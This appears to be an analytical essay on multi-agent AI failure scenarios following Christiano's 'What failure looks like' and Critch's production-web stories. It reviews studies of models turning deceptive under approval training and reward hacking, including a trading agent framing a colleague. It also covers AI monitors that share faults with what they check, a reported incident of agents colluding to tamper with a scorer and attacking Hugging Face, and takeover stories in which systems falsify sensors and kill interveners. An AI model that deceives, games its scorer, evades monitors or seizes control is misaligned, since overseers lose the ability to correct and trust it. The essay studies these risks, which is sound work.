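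Competition still played a part in Christiano's account. In the same exchange, he wrote that organizations with measurable goals tend to outcompete the rest and so control a growing share of resources. Unlike the trap in the payoff table, this doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. Imagine two equally large firms, one that pursues a measurable goal and grows by 10 percent a year, and one that pursues something harder to measure and grows by 5 percent. After thirty years, the first firm has about 80 percent of their combined size, even if the second never compromised. Like the trap, this process needs at least two principals, but it only spreads a failure that already exists between each principal and its proxy. That failure could also occur in a world with a single principal who had chosen a bad proxy.

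### Language models trained to win an audience

An experiment could in principle separate the effect of competition from the effect of optimizing a proxy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a fairly closely related study, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes or attention, and measured whether the models became less honest.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two competing pitches. Another language model played twenty customers with different personal histories, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election task used candidates' biographies, and the social media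 task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but not by much. Their win rates were between 0.08 and 7.51 percentage points above 50 percent, which would be a tie. In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

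El and Zou used another language model to look for harmful content in the messages. It increased in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of harm. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the source article gave at least 78. Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

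Some of the headline percentages reflect small changes in the underlying counts. Under the simpler training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. That training made the model less honest but improved its win rate by only 0.08 points. The study's abstract also pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first number is a gain in win rate, not sales, and the two come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation.

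The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of personal histories. The gains in win rate persisted. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

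This is useful evidence for proxy failure. Audience approval is the measured attribute and accuracy the unmeasured one, and training on approval made the models less accurate in most cases, despite instructions to be truthful. It is much weaker evidence about competition. Both pitches in a training comparison came from the same model, and the customers' choice between them served to score them. No rival seller was adapting in response, and no principal risked going out of business. The main experiments compare trained models with untrained ones. Isolating the effect of competition would also require training a seller without rivals for just as long, on how willing each customer was to buy, and checking whether it lied less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some reason to expect that it would lie too.

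Two papers on bargaining and bidding bear on the same question, though neither repeats El and Zou's experiment. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among language models in simulated bargaining, and warns that such behaviour could appear outside the laboratory when people train agents to maximize financial gain. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes nearer to separating the effect of competition from other causes. It found that bidding agents were already deceptive before they had any chance to adapt to competition, so at least some of the dishonesty in these simulated markets doesn't depend on that adaptation. Explicit permission to deceive made the agents do it more often, but it didn't make them more successful.

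## Influence-seeking systems: does the failure need many of them?

Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that the danger exists whether the reasoning "occurs within a single computer" or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". Part II of the 2019 post describes many AI systems, with automated companies, police forces and armies gaining influence side by side and then failing together. If AI improves very fast, Christiano expected the same basic problems, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world."

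The reduction test mostly supports him. The table below counts by product and by institution, as before.

| Step in Part II | With one AI system | With one human |
|---|---|---|
| Training searches over many policies | Still happens | Still happens |
| An influence-seeking policy scores well | Still happens | Still happens |
| Tests reward looking good | Still happens | Still happens |
| Automated safeguards fail | No second system to act as a safeguard, so people oversee the system themselves | Still happens |
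| Influence grows through many channels | Still happens if the system has many users | Fewer channels |
| A correlated failure is beyond repair | No cascade, but the one system can still stop obeying | Still happens, but probably later |

### How training could produce an influence-seeking system

The first step involves many policies, but these are only candidates within a training process. Even a developer who plans to deploy a single system searches through many of them.

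The commenter John Maxwell doubted that the search would favour influence-seekers. In a video he linked, an AI system playing a boat-racing game collects bonus items instead of finishing the race. Maxwell argued that if pleasing the developers were the best route to influence, the boat should have finished the race to win their trust, so that they would leave the game running and it could collect items forever. He didn't think that giving the system a model of its human supervisor would change this. Christiano replied that he was worried about influence-seeking emerging inside a system through selection, from variation that is random at the lowest level. He was mostly not worried about a system that receives a goal and works out that influence would help achieve it.

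Four years after the post, Erich Grunewald asked whether the argument was circular. He thought training should favour whatever raises the score, whether or not it also brings influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that getting them requires doing well in training, and do well for that reason. Training could therefore select this policy even though the training objective has nothing to do with paperclips.

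That example needs only one policy and one developer, but it assumes that the policy already has long-term goals and understands how training affects them. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested that seeking influence might take more computation than simply doing the task, in which case developers could partly suppress it by favouring policies that compute less.

Testing for good behaviour can make matters worse, because an influence-seeking policy has a reason to learn what the tests reward. Suppose one in ten of the policies that score well in training seeks influence. The developer runs ten behaviour tests with independent results and discards every policy that fails any of them. Straightforward policies are occasionally clumsy and pass each test 90 percent of the time, while influence-seeking policies have learned what the tests reward and pass 99 percent of the time. After ten tests,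 influence-seeking policies make up about 22 percent of the survivors instead of 10 percent. If the tests instead detect something these policies can't fake, so that they pass each test only 80 percent of the time, their share falls to about 3 percent. The developer may then deploy just one survivor, in which case the danger is the chance that this policy seeks influence.

Developers' tests do miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of such severe misalignment from its pre-release auditing. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The earlier audits may not have included a situation that brought out the behaviour, so their failure to detect it doesn't show that the models were hiding anything from the auditors.

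### Whether cheating in training spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers have tested whether a model that learns to do this in training also misbehaves elsewhere, but they have tested only one model at a time.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then looked for misbehaviour outside programming. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant at a financial firm. It learns that if one more human portfolio manager turns out to have broken securities rules, the board will expand the AI trading programme, which would give the model more influence. It can invent a violation and frame a colleague.

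Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. However, the combined misalignment score averaged ten measures, so it is only weak evidence about influence-seeking in particular.

During training, some models received an extra instruction stating that passing the tests was their only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. They also cheated, but they were only about as misaligned as models that had never learned to cheat. So two models can both learn to get high scores by cheating and still behave very differently elsewhere. This supports Christiano's claim that developers can't tell from a training score what kind of system they have.

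Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in a debate designed to change its mind. Testing its stated beliefs would have falsely reassured the developers, because after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

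The effect is less consistent in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the possible cheats, all four learned to use them in most settings, but wider misalignment varied greatly. One run of the smallest model, which had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents rather than from the prompt, framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials. The largest model became hardly any more misaligned after learning to cheat from the prompt, and in another experiment it became less misaligned.

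A single model with a single developer can therefore pick up harmful habits from a badly scored task, though it often doesn't. This evidence still falls short of the failure described in Part II. The researchers built tasks that rewarded cheating, and their scenarios gave the model an immediate chance to misbehave. They didn't look for a system that protects its influence over months while doing unrelated work.

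### When AI systems guard other AI systems

Christiano compared attempts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems. These attempts work only while the suppressor understands the situation better than the influence-seeker does. Once the influence-seeker can outthink the people watching it, it can avoid detection and may even take over the safeguard to gain more influence. If AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the safeguards have to be AI systems too, but training them may also produce influence-seekers.

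An automated safeguard adds at least one AI system, so this step is single/multi (one human stakeholder, several AI systems) even when one company owns them all. Removing the safeguard doesn't prevent the failure, because it leaves people to deal alone with a system they can't outthink.

A second system helps if it doesn't share the faults of the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when one language model marks another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The judge treats its own answers as correct, so it accepts a wrong answer whenever both models make the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. They also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge rejects a correct answer when its own answer is wrong.

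An automated safeguard would have both problems. It would miss faults it shares with the system it inspects, and it would be a poor judge of anything much more capable than itself. Unlike the models in these experiments, an influence-seeking system would also be trying to get past the judge.

### Channels for gaining influence

Early in Part II, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful. They earn money for themselves and their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people will consult them, and try to make people happy. Each new customer or advisory role gives them another way to gain influence, and Christiano wrote that a "messy distributed world" keeps creating more of these opportunities.

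He also thought that avoiding end-to-end optimization (training a whole system for its final result) might help prevent influence-seeking from arising. People would understand the system's reasoning better and so have more control over it. Dividing work among many separately built systems could therefore make an influence-seeker less likely to appear, but more likely to succeed once it does.

The number of ways to gain influence depends more on the number of users than on the number of AI systems. If a bank, a ministry and a power company all use one AI product, that product has three ways to gain influence, while three products from unrelated developers might have only one each. A system with a single user can still gain whatever that user controls, which may be enough if the user is a national government or the laboratory that trains the next generation of AI systems.

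Having many systems could also protect people, because some might misbehave too early and warn everyone else. Christiano imagined an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system that seizes resources and resists attempts to shut it down. In a later review of the post, a commenter called niplav observed that acting before the others would give a system an advantage but also alert humans. A single patient system wouldn't have rivals pressuring it to act early.

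Christiano was less hopeful about warnings. People would probably understand the general danger but find it hard to say how large it was, and precautions might be expensive, so they might do nothing until they saw a clear warning. And if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure before the one they couldn't repair.

### Failing together

The cascade at the end of Part II is the only step that needs several AI systems by definition, because each failure has to set off others. Christiano expected people to make the cascade worse, because they would be afraid and the incentives that normally keep them working would break down.

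How far a cascade spreads depends on how many more failures each failure causes. If there are a great many systems and each failure causes another 0.5 on average, one initial failure leads to two in total, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If each causes another 0.9, the total is ten. Once each causes at least one more, the expected total is limited only by the number of systems left to fail. A modest increase in how tightly systems depend on one another can therefore turn a minor failure into a collapse.

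A cascade isn't the only way for systems to fail together. They can also share a fault. Imagine that twenty AI systems run a country's services, and that each has a probability of 0.05 of failing in any given month. The country can't cope if ten or more fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

P(10 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*), for *k* from 10 to 20,

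where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of twenty. The sum is about 0.000000011, or roughly once in 88 million months.

If a shared fault also has a 0.01 probability each month of disabling all twenty systems, ten or more will fail together about once in a hundred months. This makes the catastrophe nearly 900,000 times more likely, although the shared fault is only one-fifth as likely as an ordinary failure of one system.

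The country might not notice the shared fault. Suppose the systems' separate failures become slightly rarer, with a probability of 0.0404 in months without the shared fault. Each system then still fails in 5 percent of months, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 is 0.05. An inspector who studies one system's record will find nothing unusual. To see the difference, the inspector has to compare systems. Any two fail together in about 1.2 percent of months, compared with 0.25 percent if their failures were independent. Even this difference may take years to appear, because there is a 70 percent chance that the shared fault never occurs in the first three years.

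Adding more systems wouldn't help, because the shared fault would still disable all of them once in a hundred months, even if there were two hundred. If the fault comes from one underlying model, counting by model would find only one system. The systems fail together because they are too similar, though the failure looks like a problem of many AI systems.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

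Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

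Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying from several companies therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

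They also simulated a job market in which each employer uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With twenty employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of that gap is appropriate, since accurate models should agree on which applicants are unsuitable.

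The evidence supports the assumption of shared faults, but it doesn't establish the probability of 0.01 used in the invented country. Comparing with chance also makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract careful people too. And a wrong answer in an exam is very different from a power station's controller shutting down.

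### Would the systems act together?

A shared fault needs no decision by anyone, but in Part II influence-seeking systems also *choose* to stop behaving well once society can no longer recover, because they then have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they would. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another and strengthen the safeguards against it. He compared their defection to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which the world might not recover from but which is unlikely unless the leaders can make commitments to one another that will hold afterwards.

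Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might eventually offer influence-seeking systems a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within existing institutions. They might expect humans to take back what they had lost, or see a chance to seize human resources in the confusion. Humans might also give them more power to deal with the crisis. Dai didn't think the systems would need strong commitments. In early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords in what he called a correlated "military commander failure". He thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they don't see how a coup would further their values.

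The disagreement is partly about numbers that neither side had. Suppose a system has 4 units of influence and will keep them if nothing happens. A successful revolt would give it 10, and a failed one would leave it with none. If it cares only about expected influence, it will join when the chance of success is above 40 percent. A system that already has 8 units needs a chance above 80 percent, which is Ngo's point about having more to lose. But if the system with 4 units expects humans to reduce its share to 2, a chance above 20 percent is enough. A war or natural disaster can raise the chance of success for every system at once, so they could all act at the same time without communicating.

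Ngo answered that the key issue was whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually cross that threshold if alignment remained unsolved. The main alternative he could see was that they expected to gain control of most of the universe anyway and so had no reason to cause a disruption, an outcome he considered almost as bad.

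Ngo said he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly *in this way*. He thought the systems probably would cross the threshold, but he was very unsure, because it depended on factors like how many powerful systems were mostly aligned and whether attack was easier than defence. In a later comment, he complained that the post was too vague for readers to tell a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one. He asked whether AI systems would have to control the military or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them individually. By then he found the scenario less likely than before.

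Ngo's objection holds only in a world with many AI systems, because a single system with enough power doesn't need allies and has no rival that can police it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out how closely Part II follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older story, in which an AI system prepares in secret, turns on its makers and takes over. Applying the reduction test to remove the other systems turns Part II into that story, with one fewer obstacle for the AI system. But the single system must then gain all the influence that many systems share in Part II.

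Copies of one model fall somewhere between one system and many separate ones. If they reason alike, each has reason to expect the others to decide as it does. Twenty copies could therefore act together much more easily than twenty systems from rival developers.

### Military force and a divided humanity

Carl Shulman's main complaint about the post's end state concerned robot armies. In his view, badly aligned AI systems would end up controlling or creating military power and take everything from humanity, which by then couldn't fight back even if united.

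Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II. But he expected failure to come before an army of robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He worried that stressing this point would make unity and stability look like a solution when they would only buy time. He thought stressing the army could also mislead people, since they would be in trouble with or without a literal one. Shulman accepted that AI systems could act earlier, since humanity isn't united in practice, but he still wanted readers to know that AI systems would end up in control of coercive force either way. Christiano conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by his example of military leaders whose orders are ignored.

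Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether an AI takeover would need an army. She could imagine a takeover that worked mostly by persuasion and manipulation, with humans doing most of any fighting.

The number of humans, unlike the number of AI systems, matters to this failure. An influence-seeking system can exploit a war between rival states, and Christiano expected many humans to sympathise with the AI systems in a conflict. A single world government would remove some of these opportunities, but in his view it would only delay the failure, because the influence-seeking systems would still exist and keep getting stronger.

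### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

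The label depends on what counts as one AI system. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she began the investigation thinking that several subagents of one initial agent might have been responsible, among other possibilities. She and her colleagues instead found about 1,200 completely separate agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. With OpenAI as the principal, the incident is single/multi if each running copy counts as a system, but counting by model leaves only two systems. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the METR report, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased internal model. Hugging Face was an affected outsider that had delegated nothing to these agents.

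The investigators studied the agents' written reasoning to find out why they joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or access that the agents could share. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This motive is closer to Part I than to Part II, because the agents pursued a score that was a proxy for hacking ability. An influence-seeking system would also pursue a high score, so influence-seeking is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the motive. The agents also joined a common effort, whereas in the kind of cascade Christiano described, one system's failure pushes others into unfamiliar conditions.

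The incident shows that hundreds of separate copies can work together even when their developer intended to keep them apart. It provides much less evidence about the disagreement between Ngo and Dai. The agents all came from one developer, were mostly copies of one model, and faced the same scorer, so they had little reason to oppose one another. In Ngo's difficult case, the systems have opposing interests, and some would try to prevent a catastrophe because they would lose influence in it.

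## Faulty delegates or too many of them: what causes the failure

Reducing a story to one human or one AI system doesn't make the AI any less faulty. Another way to look for the cause is to keep everyone in the story and ask whether the failure would still happen if every AI system did what its own principal wanted.

If every AI system did what its principal wanted, the failure in Part II would not occur, almost by definition, since an influence-seeking system ends up working against its principal. In Part I, a police force that wanted safe streets would get them, but a profit-seeking corporation could still manipulate consumers.

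The corporation might also dislike the result but be unable to stop without losing to a rival. So it also matters whether principals can make and keep agreements with one another. For example, two companies might fish the same bay, each with an AI system running its boats, and overfishing would ruin both.

| | The companies keep to a quota | The companies have no quota, or break it |
|---|---|---|
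| **AI systems do what the companies want** | The fish survive | Each system catches all it can, because its company would lose by holding back |
| **AI systems don't do what the companies want** | The companies mean to respect the quota, but their systems falsify the records and overfish | The companies race each other, and their systems also deceive them |

In this bay, either fault is enough to ruin the fishing, so repairing only one doesn't help if both are present. Other failures may happen only when both faults are present, in which case repairing either one would prevent them.

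### Agency rent and Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist, took the 2019 post to be about faulty delegates. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he objected that the post doesn't fit what economists know about principals and agents (the delegates whom principals pay). He had earlier used research on economic growth to argue against a different scenario, in which an obscure AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over the world within a weekend.

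His objection depends on agency rent, which is what a delegate keeps, beyond the cost of its work, because nobody can fully monitor it. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a salesman for a day. Working hard takes effort worth $10 to him and gives an 80 percent chance of a sale. Idling takes no effort and gives a 40 percent chance. If the shopkeeper could watch him, she would pay $10 for hard work. She sees only whether he makes the sale, so she offers a bonus for it, which must be at least $25 to make hard work as attractive as idling. With a $25 bonus, he gains an average of 0.8 × 25 − 10 = $10 by working hard and 0.4 × 25 = $10 by idling. If he works hard, he expects to earn $20 for $10 worth of effort, and the extra $10 is his rent.

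Competition can remove the rent. If several salesmen had savings and wanted the job, they would offer to pay up to $10 for it in advance. Rents last when delegates have few rivals, or when they can't pay in advance and the principal can't fine them for failing.

Hanson expected rents and other losses from delegation to grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If AI doubles what people get done, they lose about twice as much to their delegates and still come out ahead. He thought Christiano could be right only if the losses grew so much faster than the gains that people ended up catastrophically worse off, and he knew of no support for this in the literature. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when principals can't see what agents know or do, when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when agents can coordinate, but not that it gets harder when agents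 are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents still tend to be modest.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse with more capable people to choose from. But the child has some protection, because other adults can notice theft and courts can punish it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that we can't count on institutions to do this with powerful AI agents. Christiano later told Filan that the comparison with a bad employee was "not that bad", except that there would be something like ten bad employees for every human. If the monarch's courtiers, judges and guards all have the same fault, the child has nobody to appeal to.

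### What the economic models assume

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched the literature that Hanson had appealed to for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent. They found only two, even after consulting several contract theorists. Economists usually study a firm that understands more than the individual it deals with, or two parties who are equally rational. The modest rents that Hanson cited therefore come mostly from models in which the principal is as brilliant as the agent, so they are of little use for predicting what happens when the agent is far more capable.

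Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who pays for lower carbon dioxide emissions and expects the agent to store carbon underground. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also lower emissions but indirectly kill everyone, the principal may pay for that instead. Garrett thought economists gave cases like this little attention because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions. He warned against reading the literature as evidence that such cases can't happen.

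A further assumption is that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable while people are still using AI, because people would soon stop using systems that broke their agreements. A commenter doubted this, because people might not notice the breaches or might find AI so useful that they put up with them.

Even the size of ordinary rents is hard to predict. More complex tasks are harder to monitor, which raises rents, but AI systems are easy to copy, which could increase competition and lower rents. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rents. They weakened the claim after Wei Dai pointed to a standard model in which agents extract none.

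Hanson replied to this review that people can complain about limited models in any field, and that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case. He also thought that real delegation must involve plenty of surprises, so economists would have changed their models if ignoring surprises had made them fail. He has a point about the burden of argument, since a gap in the literature doesn't show that rents would be large. But Carlier and Davidson's main complaint was more specific than he allowed. The models leave out a difference in ability, which is what people worry about with AI.

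Experiments on AI systems could provide more direct evidence. A commenter under Hanson's post cited a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, which found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its alignment training than GPT-3.5 did. A system can therefore fail its user partly because it follows its developer, which complicates the question of whether it serves "its own principal".

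### A smaller share of a richer world

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it didn't. He expected humans to become richer in absolute terms, but he also expected rents to enrich AI systems as a group, giving humanity its first competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict. Humans also care about what fraction of the future they control, and that fraction would shrink.

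People can get richer and lose control at the same time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose humans own everything at first, AI systems do all the work, and total wealth doubles every year. The AI systems keep 5 percent of the growth on human-owned wealth as rent, and all the growth on wealth they already hold. Human wealth therefore grows by a factor of 1.95 each year. After thirty years, humans are about 500 million times richer than they were, but they own only 47 percent of the total.

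These humans have no reason to regret delegating if they care only about wealth, but they have a serious one if the AI systems may one day fight them for the rest of it. The economic models don't cover that fight because they include what an agent gains from its task but not what it does with the gains afterwards. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses honest wages to buy a gun and later shoots the principal.

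Hanson mentioned that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but he called this a different worry from Christiano's. After Christiano's reply, the two worries look much more alike. Both still depend on AI systems being able to keep some of what they gain. Many systems stop running when a task ends, and Hanson and Christiano agree that without rents, most of the wealth AI produces could go to the people who own the systems.

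Carlier and Davidson admitted that Hanson's reading was reasonable, because the 2019 post seemed to describe life getting worse. They also reported a doubt from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observed that people have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has kept improving. This counts against a story in which proxies make people poorer, but less so against one in which people do well until they lose a conflict.

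### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch shifted attention from the individual delegate to competition. In his stories, AI leads to human extinction even though no single person or machine causes it. "Multipolar" describes a future with several AI-enabled powers, none of which dominates.

The main story, which he labels 1a, begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the assistants can direct staff and even handle some conflicts. Firms that don't use them fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. One of these firms develops an engineering assistant that can also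 improve the management assistant. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms.

For a while people benefit enormously. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, gradually run out.

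Critch explains this with what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still ends up at the same place. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave. Critch suspected that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system might similarly fail to stop a dangerous process.

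Critch varied the story to illustrate this. In version 1b, firms automate engineering first and management later. In 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated firms, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance. All three versions end in extinction. Critch concludes that competitive pressure acts as a control loop, like a thermostat returning a room to a set temperature. Whatever order events take, faster production methods replace slower ones, including those that rely on humans.

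These variants illustrate the idea but can't confirm it, because Critch made up the endings as well as the beginnings. They also change only the order of events and who is involved. In all three, firms compete without agreeing to slow down, and their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. Separating the two causes would take one version in which firms compete but their AI systems are faithful, and another in which the systems are unfaithful but the firms don't compete.

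### Where would an aligned firm betray its shareholders?

Christiano's objection, in the comments under Critch's post, was essentially that the story lacked a version with faithful systems. He argued that a firm with aligned AI could also automate fully, join the production web and operate as efficiently as its rivals, but would use the proceeds as its shareholders wish. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other firms work to secure electricity. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would start acting against its shareholders, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Vanessa Kosoy similarly objected that the software in the story was not aligned with its own users.

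Critch answered that boards would loosen their control deliberately. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop loosening control, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement.

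He also treated alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. A system with a 0.9999 chance of making each decision as its principal would like will almost certainly get at least one of a million decisions wrong. This matters most when nobody corrects the mistakes, and the boards gave up the meetings meant for correcting them.

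Christiano thought that such a chief executive was misaligned in the most straightforward sense, because it kept the board content day to day while moving away from what the board really wanted. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could check the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition caused most of the damage. Misalignment was the main problem if checking took a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

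They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure is. Christiano argued that keeping humans alive and comfortable costs very little, so firms that do so would fall behind extremely slowly. He estimated that if a person saved 95 percent of their income while the world saved 99 percent on average, their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

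Critch described a more indirect process in which two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about power and efficiency develops within A and makes A more productive, so B copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to prompt negotiations. The AI systems do what the subculture's members want, but those members don't care whether humanity survives. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who value human flourishing and invest just as much. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values may cooperate more easily. Christiano asked for an example, and doubted that American and Chinese manufacturers would share their methods freely, since a firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them.

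Carl Shulman thought a handful of powerful governments could stop such a race, because loyal AI advisers would warn leaders that the race was going to kill them along with everyone else, and governments have so far avoided nuclear war under a similar threat. He believed that reasonably effective single/single alignment would eliminate most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race to human extinction this century, and about 3 percent at most for a world takeover by a single power. Neither could offer much evidence for these judgements, because nobody has seen how governments behave with such advisers.

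Shulman's view is harder to defend in the case of war. In *Flash War*, another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks and threaten massive retaliation, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. A commenter proposed a version with mostly aligned systems that are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, their leaders agree, and the war then moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, and he expected powerful AI to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and wrongly assume it was good at this one. This version is consistent with Christiano's definition of alignment, which allows for honest mistakes.

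### A failure with competent regulators

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI better than he expected it to in reality. The word "outer" refers to the goal that people set in training. In this story, AI systems correctly learn the goal of producing results that humans will later judge to be good, but that goal is still a proxy.

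As automated factories and investment funds become too complicated to understand, people begin to judge them by results. Early failures are embarrassing but repairable. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report strong quarterly results with no real revenue. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look good. People respond by penalizing systems for fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, installing more cameras, regulating drones and signing treaties. These measures seem to work, since nobody is dying.

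Eventually AI systems build and maintain the safeguards as well. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but these always find something frightening, so people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training records with permanently good results, so every measurement looks perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

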